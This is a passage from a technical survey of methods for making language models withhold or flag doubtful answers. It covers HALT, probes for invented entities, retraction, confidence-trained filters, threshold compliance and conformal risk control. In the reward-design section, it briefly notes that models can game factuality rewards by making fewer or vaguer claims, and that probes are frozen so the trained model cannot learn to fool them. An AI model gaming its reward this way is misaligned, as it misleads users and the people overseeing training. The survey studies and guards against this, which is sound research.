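A filter like this needs several extra model calls for every reply. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) instead trains the model to leave out the doubtful parts itself. The pretrained model writes a reply to each training prompt. A larger model, Llama3-405B, then checks the reply against reference information and marks the errors.

Most claims in a biography don't depend on each other, so HALT deletes the wrong ones and uses the rest as the training target. Each step in a mathematical solution relies on earlier ones, so HALT cuts the reply at the first error and adds "Unsure from here". To make the model more cautious, the developer samples several replies to each prompt and builds the target from one of the less accurate ones.

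A Llama3-70B model trained with HALT on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code got 87% of its statements right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. It correctly supplied only 25% of a full answer, about half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. For an answer that needs twenty statements, these averages correspond to roughly 5 right and 0.7 wrong with HALT, and 9 right and 9 wrong without it. If each right statement earns one point and each wrong one loses k points, HALT scores about +3 at k = 3, compared with −18 without it. At k = 9, HALT scores slightly below zero, which is worse than saying nothing.

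As a control, the HALT paper trained models on replies shortened at random to the same average length. The models trained with HALT achieved a better combination of correctness and completeness, which suggests that they learned something about which parts to drop.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and colleagues flag uncertain steps instead of deleting them, because removing a step from a mathematical solution often makes the rest incoherent. Their version of Qwen3-4B writes a confidence score next to each step, and the interface highlights the steps whose confidence falls below the user's threshold.

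The training data record only whether the final answer was right, so training combines the step confidences into one number and rewards the model when that number matches the outcome. One version multiplies the confidences. A wrong solution with ten steps at 0.8 each then gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which is appropriately low even though the confidence in each step is fairly high. The other version uses the lowest confidence, so the model can get 0.11 only by giving at least one step that score, which encourages it to identify the faulty step.

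On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC of the step confidences rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, reached 0.72. But the better version of the small model got only 54% of its steps right, compared with 89% for Gemini. Even with a perfect filter, it would score only 54 points per 100 steps, while Gemini's unfiltered solutions score 78 at k = 1 and 56 at k = 3.

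### Flagging names as the model writes them

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. A system can then stop at an invented name, date or citation before the user reads it. Each item gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error is often in only one part of it, such as the last digits of a year.

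Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web for the named items in thousands of long replies. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.87 on new replies, and a version that also adjusts the model with LoRA reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, reached 0.71. Probes trained only on short answers, which are cheaper to label, scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

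With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine items, the LoRA version flagged 72% of the invented ones. In a biography with eighteen genuine items and two invented ones, it would remove on average 1.4 invented items and 1.8 genuine ones. This would lower the score slightly at k = 1 and raise it by about 2.5 points at k = 3. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use. When they made the system abstain on short questions as soon as any token crossed the cut-off, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

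The probe is meant to detect invented items, so it can miss a false connection between real ones, such as crediting one chemist with another's discovery. Its labels are also noisy. In a check with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

### Taking back a claim

A model that has already written a wrong claim can still withdraw it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often three small open models do this without being asked to. In one of their examples, the question asks for a politician born in New York City and a model wrongly answers Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked about the facts separately, for example by giving Clinton's correct birthplace. Then they let the model continue writing from its answer.

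Llama 3.1 8B had the highest retraction rate, at 26% of these wrong answers on one dataset. The lowest rate for any model was 1.5%. Yang and Jia also trained a probe on unrelated trivia to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the models' own answers, the probe predicted retraction better than correctness. When they steered the activations towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, including right ones. Steering the other way almost eliminated retractions. A model can therefore have knowledge that contradicts its answer without that knowledge affecting its activations as it writes.

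Stopping early also prevents retraction. Llama usually ended its reply right after the name. Adding the word "is" to make it continue raised its retraction rate from 26% to 57% on one dataset but made no difference on the other.

Fine-tuning on examples of retraction raised the share of wrong answers that Llama withdrew on the first dataset from 26% to 85%, but it also raised the share of right answers withdrawn from 3% to 24%. The test set contained about as many right answers as wrong ones. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves while working on a problem.

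When a model doesn't retract an error, the text it generates next tends to support that error. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It wrongly answered no and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across three kinds of question, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false supporting claims when they were presented alone, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

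Zhang and colleagues trace this to the first word of the answer. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before working through the problem, and training had taught them to continue a text consistently. Asking them to reason first greatly reduced the errors, though a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to others. Both models are old, and the questions were deliberately too hard to answer in one step, but the mechanism is still a reason to deal with a doubtful claim as soon as it appears. A filter that runs at the end has to find both the original error and everything the model wrote to support it.

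### Rewarding corrections with probes

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire use probes to decide when a model should reconsider a claim. As Gemma 3 12B writes, one probe locates its factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. During reinforcement learning, two more probes score the retractions and corrections and supply most of the reward. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to learn to fool them.

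The full system, which picks the best of 32 attempts at each repair, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors before any repairs and 13 from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting each repair into the text before the model continued, which made its later claims more reliable. Prasad and colleagues think the inserted repairs teach the model to be more careful in the rest of the reply. The full system also made slightly fewer claims overall, 59 per reply instead of 64.

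Much of this gain doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original model, with the same probes and its own repairs inserted, achieved a roughly 30% reduction. The probes missed 44 of every 100 false claims that the trained model wrote. Of the 56 they caught, the system corrected about 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

The main advantage of the probes is their cost. They cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the repairs by web search would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps. The probes were still trained on labels from Gemini, and a similar Gemini set-up judged the final results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could go unnoticed.

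Any reward for factual claims also has to avoid encouraging uninformative ones. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* splits replies into single facts, checks whether each is true and informative, and uses the results to reward individual tokens. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* warns that models can exploit continuous factuality scores by making fewer or more generic claims. It instead rewards a reply only if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents, which cut false content in Qwen3-8B's long replies by 39%. Short replies are also more likely to pass that test, but the paper found the all-or-nothing reward harder to exploit in practice. The Goodfire model shows no sign of this problem. Without inserted repairs, it made 63.4 claims per reply, compared with 63.6 for the original model.

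### What a deletion can hide

A filtered reply can mislead even if every remaining claim is true. In one example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4's reply listed four people called John Estes, with a note that more information was needed to tell which one the user meant. The filter kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes and his dates, so the reader can no longer tell that the question was ambiguous.

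Deletion can also change the meaning of what is left. If a filter removes the claim that the chemist moved to Toronto, "She worked there for ten years" may seem to refer to Leeds. In a proof, removing one step can leave the conclusion without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore aims to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. HALT more simply cuts the answer at the first error, but this discards any later work that would have been right.

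Marking doubtful parts instead of deleting them avoids some of these problems. A variant of HALT labels these parts "Uncertain". Its unmarked text was about as accurate as replies from the version that deletes them, and its full replies were about as complete as those after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the wrong claims stay in the reply with a caveat.

### Saying what is missing

A model can also replace the answer with an explanation of why it can't give one. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a model with 3 billion parameters to do this for questions that lack necessary information. One example states that cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A useful reply is "I don't know" with an explanation that y is undefined.

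On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. A small judge model compares the explanation with a reference. Any other response earns 0. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. A separate point for correct formatting doesn't affect the choice between answering and saying "I don't know".

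Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, p the chance of solving it if it is answerable, and c the chance of explaining correctly what is missing if it isn't. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

u × (0.3 + 0.7c) − (1 − u) > (1 − u) × p.

Under this reward, a model that is sure to solve any answerable question (p = 1) should abstain when u is above 67% if it can always say what is missing, but only above 87% if it never can. The reward does not train the model to withhold a doubtful answer to an answerable question, because a wrong answer to such a question earns more than "I don't know".

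The training raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained from 9% to 68%. The model also identified what was missing on 55% of these questions, up from under 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, did so on 47%. Most of this improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The 55% fell to 9% without the fine-tuning and to 50% without the extra reward for explanations.

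Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, which Liang and colleagues present as evidence that the model kept its ability to answer. But the same training without unanswerable questions raised it to 67.5%, so training the model to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points. The model trained to abstain also answered "I don't know" to 20% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for the version trained without unanswerable ones.

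## Setting the threshold inside or outside the model

A developer can apply a threshold inside or outside the model. Inside the model, the threshold can be part of the prompt or the training, so that the model itself writes "I don't know". Outside the model, a filter scores each finished answer and withholds it if the score is too low. The filter applies whatever cut-off the developer sets, but a model may not follow a threshold in its prompt.

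### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule next to each question, and they tested this on the four frontier models from their filter experiment. They added a line to each SimpleQA question saying that abstaining would earn 50%, 75% or 90% credit. In another condition, they told the models never to abstain.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows the average score per question at a penalty of k = 1. In the last column, the models also used the consistency filter described in the first section.

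| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every score. The instruction never to abstain also worked. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when given no rule, and this instruction raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

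All four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they had not adjusted enough to the stated threshold. The filter also improved their scores at these penalties, so even models that react to a stated threshold gained from a second check on their answers. Kalai and colleagues did not tune the models or equalise their costs, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them.

An older model, GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern. Moon reports that in work by Kumaran and colleagues, it abstained more when its instructions set a higher threshold, but still abstained on 47% of items when the threshold was only 10%.

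### What following a threshold requires

Moon defines a model as complying with a stated threshold t if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above t. For compliance to be useful, the model needs a way to abstain, it has to compare t with a probability of being right, and that probability has to be informative. An instruction that offers "I abstain" as a possible reply meets only the first requirement.

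An evaluator can't observe the model's probability directly but can test whether its answers are consistent with compliance. If the stated threshold doesn't change what the model believes, a compliant model's coverage never increases as t rises, and it never answers a question at t = 0.9 that it declined at t = 0.5. Failing either check rules out compliance, but a model can pass both without complying, for example by declining every question.

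An abstention rate at a single threshold doesn't show whether the model abstained on the right questions. Suppose a model abstains on 90 of 100 questions at t = 0.75. That is correct if all 90 withheld answers had less than a 75% chance of being right, but a serious mistake if 40 of them had a 95% chance. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to vary t and look at which questions the model answers.

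### How open models respond

Moon ran such an evaluation on 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), taken from three stages of post-training in each of four open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The models had 3 billion to 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

Every prompt in the main comparison stated the threshold in the wording used by Kalai and colleagues. Half of the prompts also had the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. It includes three larger models that Moon tested separately.

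| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Rule and line, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

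At t = 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The line still raised abstention from 4% to 54% when there was no scoring rule.

Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, which might partly explain why it barely changed. But in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. When the prompt contained only the rule, a higher threshold made the 12 checkpoints abstain 5.5 points less, although it should have made them abstain more.

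The models also made inconsistent decisions on individual questions. Under the rule alone, an average of 13.5% of questions got a set of decisions that no model with fixed beliefs could make while following the rule, such as declining at a threshold of 0.5 but answering at 0.75. The share reached 40% for one checkpoint. This experiment can't rule out that stating a threshold changes a model's confidence.

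Other changes of wording affected the abstention rate more than the threshold value did. At t = 0.75, the model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when the wording permitted abstaining but mentioned no threshold.

One possible explanation is that the models understand the rule but don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer to a question, gave it a probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when t is 0.5 and withholds it when t is 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037.

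They did somewhat better, at 0.18, when the prompt contained only the numbers and not the question. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question included. Yet in the table, their abstention hardly changed with t when they had to judge their own answers. Some models may also not have relied fully on the number they were given, since Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimate about as much weight.

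It is less clear whether the models at least chose the right questions to decline. With only the rule in the prompt, they withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than if they had declined the same number of questions, chosen by lowest P(True). But this figure varied widely between checkpoints and depended on how the grader recognised abstentions. In more than a third of the replies it counted as abstentions, the first sentence did not show that the model was abstaining.

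All 12 checkpoints scored below the always-abstain baseline at t = 0.75 with the rule alone. But a model can score well without complying with the rule. OLMo 2 32B scored +33 per 100 questions at that threshold, although its abstention rate stayed between 36% and 40% whatever the threshold.

### Moving the threshold out of the model

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using the same 12 checkpoints. Each model answered every question and then rated its answer with P(True). A filter showed the answer only if the recalibrated rating was above t. The table compares the filter with the added line about abstaining, giving coverage and the score per 100 questions at the penalty that matches each threshold.

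| Threshold | Penalty k | Line: coverage | Line: score | Filter: coverage | Filter: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7% | +5 | 46% | +18 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 9% | +3 | 17% | +5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8% | −5 | 4% | +1 |

The filter's coverage necessarily falls as the threshold rises. Its advantage is clear at 0.5, could be chance at 0.75, and is small at 0.9 compared with the penalty for a single error. Most of the advantage at 0.5 probably comes from answering more questions, because when both methods answered the same number, the answers selected using P(True) were not clearly better than the models' own selections.

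The filter also had an advantage, because Moon recalibrated it on labelled answers from the same set of questions. Even so, it scored below a perfect filter, which would have shown every right answer and no wrong ones, and scored about 47 at each threshold.

### Training a model to read the threshold

If models ignore a stated threshold, a developer could train them to use it. Moon tried this with the final version of OLMo 3 7B, using LoRA and 2,276 questions from TriviaQA. When the prompt stated no rule or prohibited abstaining, the training target was always an answer. When it stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the target was an answer only if the recalibrated P(True) was above that threshold. This trained the model to make the filter's decisions itself, and Moon tested whether it could also do so at thresholds not used in training.

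The trained model could not do so reliably. It answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an unseen threshold that was more lenient and should have led it to answer more. At 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, it answered 4%, 1% and 0%. At 0.75, it withheld 94% to 95% of the correct answers whose recalibrated scores were above the threshold.

The learned abstention also depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised coverage at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%. When Moon restated the threshold as a penalty for errors, the model answered 32% to 42% of questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

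The model chose which questions to decline better than a rule based on surface features of the question, but no better than a rule based on which questions other models got right. Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are difficult in general rather than which ones it couldn't answer itself. Abstention fine-tuning carries the same risk.

The choice of training thresholds may have caused part of the problem. At 0.9, one of the two thresholds, only 3.3% of OLMo 3's training questions had an answer as the target, so training at that threshold taught the model little except to abstain. Moon therefore trained another version with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which also used 50% more examples.

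This version answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, so its coverage now fell as the threshold rose, as it should. Inconsistent decisions dropped from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%. It also beat the always-abstain baseline at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, by 8 and 5 points per 100 questions.

But it did no better than the baseline at 0.75, and asking for a short reply still made it answer 93% of questions. It also failed a test that Moon had set in advance. At an unseen threshold, its decisions should have matched the filter's decisions at that threshold better than the filter's decisions at a neighbouring trained threshold, but they never did. This shows that the model did not learn the training rule precisely, but it does not show that the model ignored the threshold.

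The original training recipe worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, the trained model scored +8.8 per 100 questions, while the untrained one scored −5.4. The model also selected better when trained on labels based on its own confidence than on labels from another model. One likely reason is that 29% of Qwen's training questions had an answer as the target at a threshold of 0.9, which gave it far more examples of when answering is right under a strict threshold. The result comes from a single training run and 500 questions.

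On OLMo 3, the filter scored higher than the model trained on two thresholds when the threshold was 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75. At 0.75, the filter earned 3.6 points per 100 questions, while the trained model earned about zero. At 0.9, the filter fell below the trained model, scoring −1.6, while the trained model answered almost nothing and stayed at about zero.

### Better answers or better abstention

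Moon's trained models had to follow a threshold that changes from prompt to prompt. Most abstention training has the easier aim of producing a model with one fixed level of caution. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the selective risk of these fixed-caution models with that of filters at matched coverage.

A method can have a lower selective risk for two reasons. It may give better answers, or it may be better at choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these with the formula

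r = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c,

where r is the selective risk, c is the coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of wrong answers that training has turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and that both methods answer 70. The filter withholds 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong, so D is 80%. The other 70 answers include 16 errors, a selective risk of 23%. The trained model also abstains on 30 questions, including 24 that the original got wrong, so its D is also 80%. But training has corrected six of the original's other 16 errors and made two of its right answers wrong, which leaves 12 errors and a selective risk of 17%. Since D is the same for both methods,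 the whole difference in risk comes from A.

Zhang and colleagues' results look much like this example. They trained three open models with TruthRL, using a penalty of 1 for errors, and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average across the nine combinations, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy, applied to the original model, but only 59.5% for a filter based on mean log-probability. An evaluator who compared TruthRL only with the log-probability filter would have concluded that training makes models much better at abstaining on questions they would get wrong.

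TruthRL still had the lower selective risk, because it gave better answers. The net gain in right answers was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.1% of the questions answered.

One weakness of the split is that it judges each abstention by the answer the original model would have given, although the trained model might have answered differently. If training taught the model a correct answer that it then withheld, the formula still counts the abstention as good. Since training for accuracy generally raised the number of right answers, this probably makes TruthRL look slightly better at abstaining than it is, which would strengthen the conclusion that it had no special skill at it.

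### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If the advantage of trained abstention comes from better answers, a developer could train for those directly and leave abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS (train for accuracy, then post-hoc select). The model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. After training, the filter uses a probe or another confidence score to select which answers to show.

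They compared TAPS with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, a 2026 reinforcement learning method that adjusts its reward for abstaining as training proceeds. All started from the same models and used the same training data. The table shows the average selective risk in per cent, with each filter set to the same coverage as the trained method in its row. Both filters use a probe. The margins were calculated from unrounded figures.

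| Trained method | Its selective risk | Filter on the original model | TAPS | Margin for TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 27.4 | 31.4 | 26.0 | 1.5 |
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 8.1 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 9.4 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL beat that filter by about 4 points, but lost its lead when the filter was applied to an equally well-trained model.

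The margin over TruthRL is less certain than the other two. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but these repeat the same nine combinations for three versions of TruthRL with very similar coverage. The margin also differed between models. TAPS had a selective risk 5.1 points lower than TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, but 0.3 points higher on the other two models. These results suggest that TAPS matches TruthRL on ordinary models and may beat it on reasoning models, though the test included only one reasoning model.

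TAPS also lets the developer change coverage by moving a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues tried to change TruthRL's coverage by retraining it with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage changed by less than 5 points, and not always in the intended direction.

However, the reward can control coverage in some set-ups. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, slightly narrowing the range of rewards raised Qwen3 4B's abstention rate from 0% to 41%. But a developer can find out how a change in reward affects coverage only by training the model again.

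Being able to adjust the cut-off after training matters when the threshold is strict. The version of TruthRL trained for a 75% threshold had an average selective risk of 28%, above the 25% at which answering scores no better than withholding. TAPS had 26% at the same coverage, also slightly too high. With TAPS, the developer can raise the cut-off so that the model answers fewer questions, whereas TruthRL would need another training run or a separate filter.

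Training for accuracy can damage the signals that a filter relies on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially. The probe held up because Zhang and colleagues refitted it on the trained model's activations. But better answers usually made up for a weaker signal. Training for accuracy lowered the filter's selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage, and the average reduction across all 90 was 3.6 points.

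All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions from memory. Larger models may have less to gain from accuracy training, because developers already train them heavily for accuracy.

### Training the confidence that a filter uses

Training and filtering can also be combined. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence, but leave the cut-off to a filter outside the model. The filter depends on how well the confidence scores rank answers rather than on their calibration, so they reward the ranking directly.

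Their method, RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), targets the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. The model answers 48 questions 32 times each and states its confidence every time. The system then ranks all 1,536 replies from least to most confident. The reply in place i out of n gets the weight

w = 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + ... + 1/(n − i + 1).

The reward is +w for a right answer and −w for a wrong one. With four replies, the weights from least to most confident would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a wrong answer is about eight times as large for the most confident reply as for the least confident. This reflects how a filter works, because the most confident answers get through at every cut-off.

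If the other replies stay fixed, an answer with probability p of being right earns w × (2p − 1) on average. Stating more confidence therefore raises the average reward when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. The incentive is twice as strong at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.7, but it favors more confidence in both cases. RLSR may therefore be better at separating likely answers from unlikely ones than at making the distinction a strict threshold requires, between likely answers and nearly certain ones.

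The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA questions, some with paragraphs missing. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, rewards calibrated confidence.

| Training | Selective risk at 10% coverage | At 50% coverage | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 62.2% | 0.57 |
| Accuracy only | 54.5% | 58.2% | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 46.5% | 49.6% | 0.05 |
| RLSR | 34.0% | 42.8% | 0.24 |

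RLSR was much better than RLCR at selecting which questions to answer, although its calibration was much worse. On questions that the models from all three kinds of training all got right or all got wrong, the RLSR model stated an average confidence of 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. The RLCR model's averages were 0.45 and 0.39, too close for a filter to separate right answers from wrong ones well. RLSR's advantage was smaller after training on mathematics, where selective risk at 10% coverage was 21.2% for RLSR and 23.3% for RLCR.

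RLSR kept its advantage over RLCR on six datasets that differed from the HotpotQA training questions. At 10% coverage, selective risk was 38.0% for RLSR, 46.5% for RLCR and 40.9% for the untrained model. RLSR therefore improved selection only slightly over the untrained model, while RLCR made it worse.

Luo and colleagues also tried to reach 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. They chose each model's cut-off on 1,272 questions and applied it to another 1,273. RLCR reached 81.0% on the first set but only 72.2% on the second. RLSR reached 78.9% on both.

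These percentages are based on very few answers. RLSR answered 3.0% of the second set, or about 38 questions, and got 30 right. RLCR answered 1.4%, or about 18, and got 13 right. One more right answer would have lifted RLCR above the target. The test shows how little either model could answer at this level of accuracy, but there are too few answers to tell whether RLSR meets the target reliably.

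### What a filter can guarantee

A cut-off chosen by its accuracy on a few dozen labelled answers depends heavily on chance. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central calibration problem for such filters as meeting a risk limit while answering as many questions as possible. Dong and Shinnou's upper-bound method is one solution.

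The developer chooses a list of candidate cut-offs before looking at the labels. For each one, the method computes a bound that the true error rate should rarely exceed. It then picks the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound below the risk limit. If no cut-off qualifies, it reports that it cannot meet the limit.

How many answers a filter lets through depends on which bound on the error rate it uses. If 25 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the simple bound mentioned earlier is 10.5%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of right and wrong answers, is about 6.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with a 5% error limit, the exact bound yielded a cut-off in all 100 random splits of the data and let through 72% of answers. The simple bound yielded a cut-off in only 48 splits and let through 53%.

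This method would have rejected RLSR's cut-off on the MedQA test. With 8 errors in 38 answers, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 35%, above the 25% that Luo and colleagues allowed.

The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the procedure either finds a valid cut-off or finds none. Fewer than 95% of the cut-offs it finds may be valid, because finding none also counts as a success. For Vicuna-13B, an older open model, the method found a cut-off for a 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and the average error rate in those 14 splits was 5.5%. Five bad cut-offs in 100 attempts would be within the guarantee, even if they made up more than a third of the 14 that a developer might use.

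The guarantee also covers only what the marking scheme counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as right if its wording is similar enough to the reference. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B gets 12.5% of questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues used a judge model to mark Qwen2.5-7B's answers and found errors on at least 16% of TriviaQA questions, not counting the answers that the filter had withheld. The prompts and questions may differ, but if the marking is lenient, the actual error rate under a 5% guarantee could be considerably higher than 5%.

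Finally, future questions have to resemble the labelled ones, and the confidence score has to work well enough on the subject. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far the error rates of the answers left after filtering are from their targets, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. For Llama 3.2 3B with semantic entropy, the gap was 4 percentage points on TriviaQA but 33 on a set of medical questions. The other five scores tested on this model came no closer on the medical questions.

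### Choosing where to put the threshold

The main argument for a filter is that it gives the developer control. One model can serve a quiz app at t = 0.5 and a maintenance manual at t = 0.9, and the developer can raise either threshold in seconds. A better confidence score improves the filter without any change to the model. The developer can also check a threshold against labelled data before relying on it.

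Collecting those labels takes work, though a moderate amount in Moon's experiment. At t = 0.75, a filter on OLMo 3 lost 89 points per 100 questions without recalibration, because raw P(True) was far too high. It lost 4.2 points when Moon recalibrated it with 100 labelled answers, gained 2.3 with 200, and gained 3.6 with 2,540. The labels must also come from questions like those the filter will face, since a filter that Moon calibrated on TriviaQA scored below the always-abstain baseline on PopQA at the same threshold.

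A filter also has to score every answer, which takes little compute with a probe but a lot with semantic entropy. Users may have to wait, because the system can't show an answer until it has scored it.

A model trained to abstain needs no labels or scorer once it is in use. It also keeps this behaviour when other people run it without the original developer's filter, which matters for open models. Training does require an answer key or some measure of uncertainty. A developer who already has an answer key for reinforcement learning can also use it to fit a probe, which weakens the objection that filters need labels.

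The best evidence for trained abstention comes from high penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model for a penalty of 10, and it clearly beat a filter based on RLCR's stated confidence. Moon cites this result as a reason not to conclude that filters are better in general.

However, that filter was a fairly weak baseline because it used coarse, unrecalibrated scores. Zhang and colleagues used stronger filters, but compared them with TruthRL only at thresholds up to 75%. None of these studies compares a model trained for a penalty of 9 or 10 with an accuracy-trained model that has a well-calibrated probe, so the question remains open for the uses where errors do the most harm.

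A developer can also combine a trained threshold with an external filter. The filter can withhold more of the model's answers, but it can't recover those the model has declined to give, so it makes sense to train the model for the most lenient threshold that any user will need and use the filter for stricter ones.

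## Whether abstention training carries over to new domains

A developer who trains a model to abstain on one set of questions usually wants it to abstain sensibly on others too. The new questions can differ from the training questions in four ways:

- They can come from another dataset of the same kind, such as a second collection of trivia.
- They can set another task, such as mathematics instead of factual recall.
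- They can call for abstention for another reason. A model that learned to abstain when it doesn't know a fact may meet a question that has no answer.
- They can use another wording, in the question itself or in the instructions around it.

### What a higher abstention rate can hide

A model that abstains more on new questions may not have learned which ones to abstain on. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on TriviaQA with thresholds in the prompt, then tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA Verified. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, it abstained on all of them, so it only matched the always-abstain baseline.

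Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 new questions right when it answers them all, and that after training it abstains on 60. If it picks those 60 at random, it gives about 12 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and its selective risk stays at 70%. If some skill at choosing when to abstain has carried over, it might give 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones, for a selective risk of 40%. But with a penalty of k = 3 for each wrong answer, it would score 24 − 48 = −24, so the user would still be better off with no answers.

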